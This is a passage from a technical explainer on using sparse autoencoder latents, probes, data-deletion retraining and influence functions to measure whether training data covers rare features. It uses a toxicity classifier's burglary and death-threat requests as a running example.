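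| Latent | Reference corpus | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Death threats | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Burglary | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Cheating in exams | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Forged documents | 1.6 | 0 |

With $\delta = 0$, the dataset covers four of the five latents, or 80%. At $\delta = 1$ it loses exam cheating, and coverage falls to 60%. At $\delta = 2$ the reference corpus loses forged documents, so coverage rises to three out of four, or 75%. At $\delta = 4$ the dataset loses burglary, and coverage falls to 50%. Coverage can rise or fall as $\delta$ increases because the threshold applies to both the dataset and the reference corpus. *Less is Enough* tried six thresholds from 0 to 4 and found fewer missing features at the higher ones, although the number hardly changed between 1 and 2.

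A single firing is a very weak test of coverage. A latent that fires by mistake on one token in 100,000 will fire in about 1% of texts that are 1,000 tokens long, so a dataset of 100,000 such texts will almost certainly seem to contain the feature. The result also depends on the size of the dataset. A feature that truly occurs in one text in 100,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in a dataset of 100,000 texts but only a 1% chance in a dataset of 1,000.

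An alternative is to record the share of texts in which each latent is active:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[g_i(x) > \delta]$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If burglary is active in 400 of 100,000 reference requests and in 12 of the 100,000 training requests, it has 3% of its reference frequency. An experimenter who requires at least 10% would then call burglary missing, and coverage at $\delta = 2$ would fall from 75% to 50%.

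The theory behind the recipe is also a reason to measure frequencies. *Less is Enough* derives an upper limit on generalisation error that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of latent activations in the dataset differs from that in the reference corpus. The divergence is infinite if the reference corpus activates a latent that the dataset never does, which is a reason to look for absent features first. It also grows as the frequencies of shared features move apart, which a count of present features doesn't measure. Testing the effect of rarity requires frequencies, because a feature counts as present whether the dataset has 12 burglary requests or 1,200.

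### Concepts without a latent

If burglary is rare in the texts used to train an SAE, the SAE may have no latent for it. Burglary is then absent from both $F_{\text{ref}}$ and $F_{\text{data}}$, so coverage does not fall and burglary is not listed as missing, however badly the dataset represents it.

In 2024, a project on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet found that the rarer a concept was, the larger an SAE apparently had to be to have a latent for it. The project's largest SAE had 33.5 million latents, but Shi and colleagues recount that the researchers still expected to be orders of magnitude short of the model's full set of features.

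Later work measured the effect of frequency on synthetic data with known features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divided 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made the $i$-th group's frequency $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. They then trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents that ended up representing group $i$ was approximately

$$n_i = 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

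By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets between one and two. The most common group is ten times as frequent as the rarest but gets 25 times as many latents. An SAE that is too small for its data therefore exaggerates the differences in frequency it is supposed to measure.

Training an SAE on more data helps, but the usual quality score, reconstruction, gives little indication of how much data is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the latents closely matched one in the 500-million-token SAE. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Judging the smaller SAEs by reconstruction would therefore have meant accepting a list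 of features that more data would largely replace.

An experimenter who already suspects that burglary is under-covered can add burglary texts to the SAE's training data. This doesn't help with rare features that nobody has thought of, and finding those is the main reason to use an SAE instead of a list of topics.

### General latents that stay silent

An SAE may have a latent for a feature that nevertheless fails to fire on some of the texts containing it. In absorption, a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its work. Shi and colleagues give a small example of why training can favour this. Let $v_1$ be the direction for crime and $v_2$ the direction for burglary, at right angles and both of length 1. Burglary occurs only together with crime, so the activation $h$ is $0$, $v_1$ or $v_1 + v_2$. Consider an SAE with two latents,

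$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((v_1 - \gamma v_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_2 \cdot h)$$

and decoder directions $v_1$ for the first and $v_2 + \gamma v_1$ for the second, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For a crime other than burglary, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the SAE rebuilds $v_1$ exactly. For a burglary, $z_1 = 1 - \gamma$ and $z_2 = 1$, which gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,v_1 + v_2 + \gamma v_1 = v_1 + v_2$$

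The reconstruction is perfect for every $\gamma$, but the sparsity penalty on burglary inputs is proportional to $2 - \gamma$. The penalty is lowest at $\gamma = 1$, where the crime latent does not fire on burglaries. Requiring every decoder direction to have length 1, as many SAEs do, does not remove the incentive, since the total latent activity still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1. The example does not prove that a trained SAE will learn the $\gamma = 1$ solution, because it only compares solutions within one family.

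If half of the crime requests in a dataset are about burglary, complete absorption halves the measured frequency of the crime feature. If all of them are, the crime feature would count as missing.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found this behaviour in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the feature. One latent fired on words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. According to Shi and colleagues, switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the incorrect ones, by more than 6 points, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. This shows that the "short" latent was carrying the first-letter information. Average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on three hand-set thresholds,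 so they may not apply to topics such as crime.

Widening an SAE to catch rare concepts can therefore make its general latents less reliable. Training on more data does not reliably fix this, because Ghosh and colleagues often found less absorption in SAEs trained on less data. A researcher who knows the hierarchy can count crime as present whenever any of the specific crime latents fires. Wider SAEs also tend to split one feature among several latents, and the coverage formula counts each latent separately. Missing a feature that is split into ten latents therefore lowers a dataset's coverage ten times as much as missing an unsplit feature.

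### Latents that change with the seed

SAEs are trained from random initial weights, so different seeds can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. A feature identified as missing from a dataset using one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed.

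Song and colleagues measured how this agreement varies with frequency. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and then took the average:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are decoder directions from the two SAEs, $n$ is the number of latents in each, and $M$ is a one-to-one pairing. Identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0. For SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the average was about 0.80. The rarest latents agreed much less than the common ones:

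| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latent pairs with low similarity generally differed in meaning. A language model rated how closely automatically written descriptions of the paired latents matched, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

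The two studies disagree about TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input. Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than the older SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Song and colleagues found them among the most consistent. Tuning may explain the difference, because Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the best agreement between seeds. They also measured consistency by average similarity, which is more lenient than the share of latents that match.

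SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree without either being wrong. In a synthetic test with twice as many latents as true features, Song and colleagues found that latents matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but latents from different runs matched each other with only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same feature. Shi and colleagues also describe evidence that unstable latents, though individually different, tend to lie in a set of directions that recurs across runs. For a coverage measurement, it makes sense to repeat the count with several SAEs and trust a gap only if it appears in most of them.

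### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

Researchers often identify a latent by comparing its decoder direction with a known direction for the feature. The decoder direction is what an active latent adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder determines when the latent is active. Bal tested whether the encoder and decoder agree, using the toy network described earlier, which stores 22 of its 32 features in eight dimensions.

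Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on this network's activations. The good one kept four latents per input. The other kept 13, although an average input contained fewer than two active features, and this deliberately degraded its latents. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the closest decoder direction and ran three tests:

- The fired fraction is the share of inputs containing the feature on which the latent is active.
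- Ablation sets the latent to zero and compares the drop in the network's output for that feature with the average change in its other outputs.
- Steering forces the latent on when the feature is absent and measures the rise in the feature's output.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in the good SAE.

Most of the 17 latents were poor matches, because SAEs with the degraded settings recovered only about 11% of the features at the standard threshold for a match, a similarity of 0.90. Bal's abstract nevertheless describes the 17 as having passed that threshold, and Shi and colleagues repeat the claim. In a later run with stricter control over randomness, 18 latents in the degraded SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of them never fired. The good SAE again had 2 silent latents out of 22.

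Those two cases are more troubling because their directions matched almost perfectly, with similarities above 0.999. Each involved an antipodal pair, two features that the network stores in opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for the pair, which fired for one feature but not the other because latents can't be negative. The similarity score ignores the sign, so it counted the latent as a match for both. Ablation had no effect on the undetected feature because the latent was already at zero. Steering still worked, which shows that a latent can be effective for controlling a feature it can't detect. Forcing the latent to a negative value raised the undetected feature's output 203 times as much as the average change in the other features in one case and 310 times in the other.

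The essential test for coverage is the fired fraction, the share of known examples on which a latent fires. If the burglary latent never fires on known burglary requests, a count of zero in the training data doesn't show that the data lacks such requests. The check takes one pass through the model and should come before any counting.

Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a real language model from 2019. Bal estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts, using eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven latents met a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of them never fired, which is too little data to estimate how often this happens. The lack of a match for the other 76 concepts is more striking, but 16 prompts per concept may have given poor directions. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests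 a fault in either the directions or the SAE.

### The same feature in a retrained model

Features are also harder to compare after retraining. Suppose an experimenter removes the burglary requests, retrains the classifier from new random weights and wants to know whether it encodes burglary less strongly. The burglary direction from the old network won't work, because the new network has its own internal coordinates. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and a direction from one is then meaningless in the other. Fine-tuning both versions from the same starting model should change the coordinates less, but the experimenter still has to check that the old directions work.

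An experimenter who trains a new SAE on the new network still has to match its latents to the old SAE's by whether they fire on the same texts, because the two SAEs' decoder directions belong to different spaces. If no latent in the new SAE matches the old burglary latent, the new network may have lost the feature. But rare latents often fail to match even between two SAEs trained on the same network. To interpret a failed match, the experimenter needs to know how often such failures occur between networks trained on identical data with different seeds.

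One remedy is to train a single dictionary on both models, an approach known as a crosscoder. It reads the activations $a_A$ and $a_B$ of the two models on the same text and produces one shared set of latents, which it decodes separately for each model:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b), \qquad \hat a_A = D_A z, \quad \hat a_B = D_B z$$

A crosscoder matches the two models' features from the start. A latent whose column is long in $D_A$ and close to zero in $D_B$ appears to exist only in the first model. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced some of these apparently exclusive latents to the training objective, but they do not estimate how many. This can happen because the sparsity penalty also grows with the length of each column. If the second model encodes burglary weakly, removing its column may give a lower loss than keeping it, so the feature looks absent. A revised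 objective still isolated the expected difference between models. A crosscoder can suggest features that nobody thought to test, but it can miss rare concepts for the same reasons as an ordinary SAE.

The experimenter can also keep one SAE, trained on a separate reference model, and run every dataset through that model. The latents then stay the same throughout the experiment, and the experimenter can check that the altered dataset contains fewer burglary requests and is otherwise similar. *Less is Enough* used latents from Llama 3.1 8B in this way to choose training data for models from two other families, and reported gains in both. But these latents describe only the data, not what the retrained classifier encodes.

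A fixed set of latents can also be used to compare how models behave. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on representations of words in context combined with the probabilities that language models assign to those words. Its latents pick out groups of similar words on which one model does better than another. This method would show whether a retrained model handles burglary requests worse, but not why, because it compares only the models' outputs.

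Labelled probe sets directly test whether a model encodes a feature. The experimenter collects texts with and without burglary, keeps them out of all the training data, and fits a simple classifier, or probe, to each model's activations on them. Each model gets its own probe, so the experimenter can compare how accurately the probes find burglary without matching directions between models. Probes can also help distinguish a feature that the SAE missed from one that the model encodes poorly. In a study of chess-playing networks that Shi and colleagues describe, probes fell short of a high accuracy standard on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and SAEs did worst on the same concepts. The networks themselves may have encoded those concepts weakly.

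A probe may score highly by relying on something that accompanies the feature, so a control is needed. In the same study, probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights, because castling rights are related to the number of moves played. For burglary, the experimenter could fit the same probe to an untrained network and to the trained one, then compare the scores.

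Probes can also fail on examples unlike those they were trained on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* trained probes to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The probes were about 90% accurate on the type of question used for training. Probes trained with different seeds pointed in similar directions, unlike the best SAE latents. But the probes' accuracy varied widely on other types of question and was poor on questions about celebrities. The SAE had good latents for the celebrity questions, but a search on the original questions didn't find them. A burglary probe trained only on blunt requests could similarly fail on polite ones, so the probe set needs both styles, with harmless requests in each.

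## Removing data that activate a feature and retraining

An experimenter who can find the training examples that contain a feature can delete them, train a new network on the rest and see what changes. This sets the feature's frequency directly, as in a toy model, but with real data. It works best with a feature that starts out common. Deleting the twelve burglary requests would reveal little, because the classifier already misses most burglary requests. Suppose the same 100,000 requests also include 2,000 death threats, and the classifier misses only 10% of new ones. Deleting all but twelve of the threats would make them as rare as burglary requests.

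### The procedure and its controls

The experimenter scores how strongly each training request activates the feature, for example by taking the highest value of a death-threat latent in each text, and deletes the requests that score above a threshold. The experimenter then trains a new classifier on the rest, starting from random weights because a pretrained model might already encode death threats. The classifier is tested on death threats that no training set contained, to measure how many it misses and how accurately a probe detects death threats from its activations.

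If the latent fires on only 80% of the 2,000 death threats, 400 stay in the data, and the experiment measures the effect of reducing them from 2,000 to 400 instead of to zero. Lowering the threshold removes more of the death threats but also removes requests that only resemble them.

Losing data can harm a classifier for reasons unrelated to the feature, so the experiment needs placebo arms, which are runs that delete the same amount of data without targeting the feature. Here is an invented set of results:

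| Requests deleted | Death threats left | Death threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 10% |
| 1,988 at random | about 1,960 | 11% |
| 1,988 other threats, equally difficult | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1,988 death threats | 12 | 45% |

Random deletion raises the error rate by one point, so the smaller dataset explains very little of the 35-point increase. In the third row, the experimenter controls for topic and difficulty by removing other kinds of threats that are about as long as the death threats and were about as hard for the original classifier to classify. Removing these raises the error rate by 10 points, which leaves 25 of the 35 points for the death threats themselves. That may be an underestimate, because other threats probably teach the classifier something about death threats. All four runs should also use the same number of training steps, so that the classifiers with less data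 don't get less training.

Retraining at several levels of deletion is better than retraining at one. If the error rate climbs steadily as the number of death threats falls from 2,000 to 400, 100 and 12, the rise is unlikely to come from an odd batch of deleted requests. The lowest level also allows a rough comparison with burglary, which has twelve training examples too. The classifier misses 45% of death threats at that level and 60% of burglary requests, so something other than the number of examples, such as polite wording, probably accounts for part of burglary's error rate.

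After removing the data, the experimenter has to check what is left for examples that were missed. If the feature represents death threats, for instance, some may remain because they are misspelled, quoted from someone else or part of a request about something else. Reading a sample by hand gives an estimate of how many remain. Putting a known number of examples back and retraining shows how much that many could affect the result.

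### Removing the most influential images

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on image classifiers in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained copies of ResNet-18, a small standard network, on a random tenth of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks classified about 45% of new images correctly.

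The experiment covered two concepts, snakes and high-low frequency edges. Snakes make up 17 of the classes. A high-low frequency edge is a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. Konz and colleagues fitted a probe to the network's activations for each concept. The snake probe had 4,374 training images, half of them snakes, and 170 test images. The edge probe had 362 training images and 20 test images.

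Konz and colleagues used an attribution method to choose which images to delete, rather than simply deleting those that showed the concept. The method estimated how much each training image had contributed to the probe's predictions. They deleted the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest scores, retrained the networks, and fitted new probes at the layer where both concepts had been easiest to detect. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept at any of the three deletion levels. It also did not fall when they limited the probes to a few activations, where they had expected deletion to matter more. They concluded that a network learns a concept from a broad range of examples rather than from a few special ones.

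That conclusion is compatible with the claim that rare features are weakly encoded, because the experiment may never have made either concept rare. The training set contained about 2,187 snake images, so at least roughly 1,187 remained after 1,000 images were deleted. Deleting 10,000 could have removed every snake, but the main text does not report how many of those images showed snakes. The ranking may not have favoured snakes, because it averaged each image's contribution over ImageNet's validation images, fewer than 2% of which show snakes. An image could therefore rank highly by helping the probe to identify images without snakes. Konz and colleagues suspect that the model could learn the edges from most photographs in the training set.

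Konz and colleagues also left the probes' training images unchanged, so each new probe could learn from snakes that the retrained network had never seen. A network with no snake direction might still encode scales, coils and undergrowth, and a probe could combine these to find snakes. The edge result is also very coarse, since one image out of 20 changes the accuracy by five percentage points. The experiment measured only probe accuracy, not whether the retrained networks had become worse at naming snakes.

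A more recent study shows why it matters to retrain the network as well as the probe. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for sex to a network that recognises individual gorillas. They removed all the images of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe, which changed its AUC by at most 0.016. The network had already learned from every image, so the test measures only how much the probe depends on any one gorilla.

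### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

Researchers have since removed whole subjects from language models' training data and measured the resulting failures. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a large collection of educational web pages while keeping biology, a closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text.

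Rathi and Radford used SAE latents to produce the original labels for their filter, but not to do the filtering itself. They started from a published SAE with about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each latent and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded latents with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were four standard deviations or more above their average activation. They then labelled any adjacent token that activated at least one of the 600, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This caught whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

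Running the SAE over the full collection would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on a much smaller language model, using 8.2 million labelled tokens. They then used the probe to label the rest. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894; F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the medical tokens and raises few false alarms. Requiring two latents out of 600 made the labels less dependent on any single latent, but it also meant that the experiment removed a whole domain and can't show the effect of one feature.

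In the strictest version, the network neither saw the medical tokens nor trained on predicting them. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting entire medical documents instead reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also answered common health questions correctly far less often, by a factor given in the paper as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Filtering individual tokens lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

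The biology scores show that the damage was mostly specific to medicine, but they don't replace a control that deletes an equal amount of other text. The closest thing to that control is a set of runs in which Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the filter's labels, so that it kept some medical tokens and deleted unrelated ones. This made the deletion more random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A network can apparently learn a good deal of medicine from a small amount of remaining medical text, so when deletion has no effect, leftover examples may be the reason.

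Rathi and Radford also probed the models' internal representations. A probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in unfiltered ones, especially in the larger models. But a probe that distinguished neurology from infectious disease performed worse on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the first probe only had to separate material the network had trained on from material it had not. An experimenter who checked only the broad feature "medical" would have concluded that these models encoded medicine well, although they failed medical exams. The finer distinctions are better candidates for the weakly encoded features that might cause such failures.

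O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had already filtered whole documents for larger models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with a public set of questions designed as a relatively harmless stand-in for that knowledge. The stronger of their two filters deleted documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

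The weaker filter worked the same way as the stronger one in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, deleted 4.96% of all documents and replaced them with flagged ones that the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text similar, which partly controlled for topic. O'Brien and colleagues also trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models went through their data slightly more than once.

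The filtered models fell to about chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, while their general knowledge barely changed. Fine-tuning helped show whether they lacked the knowledge or merely failed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues also took unfiltered models and suppressed the same knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the suppression but restored nothing in the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Yet they answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so they seem to have lacked particular facts more than the general features needed to understand the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did not examine how the filtered networks differed internally, so they did not test whether missing internal features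 caused the failures.

Filtering whole documents rather than individual tokens makes it harder to attribute an effect to one feature. An article that mentions a disease in one paragraph may be removed entirely, while a short medical passage can remain in an article about something else. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology prediction.

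### Constructions learned without examples

Removing data does not always cause failure. Some of the clearest counterexamples come from grammar, where researchers can define exactly what to remove. A sentence that contains a construction is direct evidence for it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines indirect evidence as information from which the learner has to infer what is grammatical.

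In 2024, Patil and colleagues tested the value of indirect evidence with a method called filtered-corpus training. They deleted the sentences that contained a construction, trained a new language model on the rest and tested whether it still gave correct sentences a higher probability than incorrect ones. One test pair contrasts "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with a version that ends in "herself". *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that deletion had little effect on these judgements in either of the models tested. However, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filters for the passive and some other constructions were less strict. They deleted only examples that used the test's own vocabulary, so the models could still learn the construction from examples with other words.

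Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days". Their search found it in 2,448 of 11.5 million utterances. They trained models with and without these utterances, replacing the removed ones with repeats of others so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. For each test phrase, a model had to prefer the correct version to all four incorrect ones, such as "a five beautiful days", so chance accuracy was 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained without the 2,448 utterances.

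Deletion therefore lowered scores by 23 points, but the models remained about 41 points above chance. Examples that the search missed could in principle explain this. It had found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, which suggests that it missed roughly 144 in the whole corpus. To see what models could learn from so few examples, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the original phrases with a scrambled version and tested whether the models learned to accept the scrambled order. The replacements made almost no difference.

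This check is useful but may underestimate the effect of leftover examples, because scrambled phrases are harder to learn than real ones. When Misra and Mahowald rewrote the phrases in the order "five beautiful a days", models trained on them scored 37% on that order, while models trained without any known examples of the real construction scored 47% on it. A few hundred leftover real phrases might therefore have a larger effect than 300 scrambled ones.

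The same comparison suggests that the rest of English helps models learn the real construction. To find out how, Misra and Mahowald also deleted related phrases. Expressions such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" treat a plural quantity as a single unit, as "a beautiful five days" does. Deleting these along with the target construction made the correct test phrases less probable. So did deleting 571,874 utterances to make "a" precede numbers as often as adjectives. Deleting as much text at random did less harm. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though they look more like the target than the other deleted phrases do. Related phrases mattered less when the training data also included the construction itself.

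Misra and Mahowald also tested the effect of variety, a possible confounder in the burglary example. They split the original utterances into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of adjectives, numbers and nouns and the other with more repetition. Models trained on the varied half generally gave new examples a higher probability. Models can therefore learn a feature better from one dataset than from another, even when the feature is equally frequent in both.

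Dai and colleagues developed a way to find useful indirect evidence without guessing what it looks like. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 constructions, they ranked all sentences except the direct evidence by their estimated influence on the model's preference for correct test sentences. They then deleted the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the direct evidence still in the data. Each new model started from the same initial weights as the original and trained on the remaining sentences in the same order.

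Deleting a construction's indirect evidence reduced accuracy on new test sentences more than deleting random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies, for all 15 constructions in all five models. The average extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences that shared vocabulary with the test reduced accuracy less, so familiar words alone do not explain the result. The effect was also specific to the construction, with a median loss of 11.4 points from deleting its own indirect evidence and 0.3 from deleting another construction's.

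Many of the influential sentences shared part of the target's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for the rule illustrated by "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". In the ESPN sentence, the pronoun agrees with a plural subject, but there is no relative clause between them.

In the five constructions with enough examples to test, deleting 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. This comparison favours indirect evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose those sentences for their influence but chose the direct ones at random. They also did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed and left in the indirect group. Most of the largest losses were in constructions that the models had barely learned. However, the original models scored 82% on a construction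 involving "only", and their score fell 42 points more than it did after random deletion, so a good test score can depend on a small part of the training data.

Indirect evidence is not always enough for language models to generalise. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to generalise to particular constructions, and they describe the generalisation found in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as weak.

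### When related data can fill the gap

A simple calculation shows when a network can do without examples of a feature. Suppose a classifier's last layer computes the score $w \cdot a$ from the activations $a$, and some set of weights $w^*$ would give the correct score on every input. Training starts from $w = 0$ and minimises squared error by gradient descent. Each step adds multiples of the training examples' activations to $w$, so $w$ can't grow in a direction that no training example activates. Training ends at $w = Pw^*$, where $P$ keeps the part of a vector that combinations of the training activations can reproduce and discards the rest. For an input with activations $a'$ that contains the deleted feature, the error is

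$$w^* \cdot a' - Pw^* \cdot a' = w^* \cdot (a' - Pa')$$

The difference $a' - Pa'$ is the part of the input's activations that is absent from the remaining data. Deleting the feature does no harm if this part is zero or does not affect the correct score.

For example, let a positive score mean "harmful", and let the correct weights be $-1$ for politeness and $+3$ for crime. If the network represents a polite burglary request as politeness plus crime, the score is $+2$, and the classifier flags the request even though it never trained on burglary. If the network instead uses a separate burglary direction in place of crime, the correct weight for that direction is also $+3$, but training leaves the learned weight at zero. The score is then $-1$, and the classifier passes the request. This calculation is only a guide to what a full network would do, because it holds the activations fixed and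 retraining from scratch would change them too.

On this account, related data should help when the missing feature is a new combination of parts that the network has learned elsewhere, as many grammatical constructions are. They should fail when the correct answer depends on an arbitrary fact, such as which drug treats a particular disease, because knowing the drugs for other diseases does not reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. They suggest this may be why filtering out toxic text has given less reliable protection than filtering out biological knowledge. Related data can also mislead when the missing examples are exceptions to the pattern, such as polite harmful requests when most other polite requests are harmless.

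The grammar and medicine experiments deleted very different amounts of data, so the contrast between them is not a clean test of this account. Misra and Mahowald removed 0.02% of the utterances in their corpus and left most of the related phrases in place, whereas Rathi and Radford removed a whole domain, including most of the text from which a model could have inferred a missing medical fact. A fairer test would use one subject and delete the data for the target feature and for related features, both separately and together. For burglary, the related data might be requests about shoplifting, trespass and picking locks. Suppose that deleting either group raises the error rate on burglary by 5 points and deleting both raises it by 40. Each group then largely makes up for the loss of the other, and an experimenter who deleted only the burglary requests would wrongly conclude that the classifier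 hardly needed the feature.

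## Estimating the behaviour change with training-data attribution

Retraining shows how a group of examples changed a model, but each group needs its own training run, so testing the toxicity classifier's 100,000 requests one at a time would take 100,000 runs. Training-data attribution is meant to estimate the same changes from a single trained model. If the estimates are accurate, an experimenter can find out which requests most affect the classifier's errors on burglary, and whether adding a new request would reduce them.

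### The influence function

The most common estimate asks what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\hat\theta$ be the network weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. To make example $z$ count more, add $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to that average, where $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number. The minimum then moves a little. Since the slope of the loss is zero at both the old minimum and the new one, differentiating that condition gives the movement:

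$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Let $\phi$ be any number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the classifier's average loss on held-out burglary requests. The chain rule turns the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ on the right is the direction in weight space that raises the loss on $z$ fastest. Training on $z$ moves the weights in the opposite direction, which explains the minus sign. If the network already fits $z$ perfectly, the gradient is close to zero, so the example has little influence.

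The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the average loss and measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave the minimum. Its inverse shrinks the weights' movement in directions that the rest of the data constrain tightly and enlarges it in the others. The gradient $\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)$ on the left measures how the behaviour changes with each weight. If $\phi$ is a loss, a positive influence means that $z$ makes the behaviour worse. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

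No one can compute this exactly for a large network, because with 7 billion weights the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. A widely used approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately. It builds the layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then re-estimates the curvature along each resulting direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 50 million.

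The derivation also requires training to have ended at a unique minimum, which rarely happens in a neural network. If training ended elsewhere, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and estimates that use the inverse Hessian are then meaningless. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant $\lambda$ to its curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies in which the estimates still disagree with real retraining, partly because of random initial weights and the details of optimisation.

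### Attributing a feature instead of an answer

If $\phi$ is the loss on one particular answer, the most influential training examples may merely share words with it. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked about revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy rules in its answer. When they grouped the training examples by SAE latent, the groups with the most influence on this answer were about legal terms, tax relief and food.

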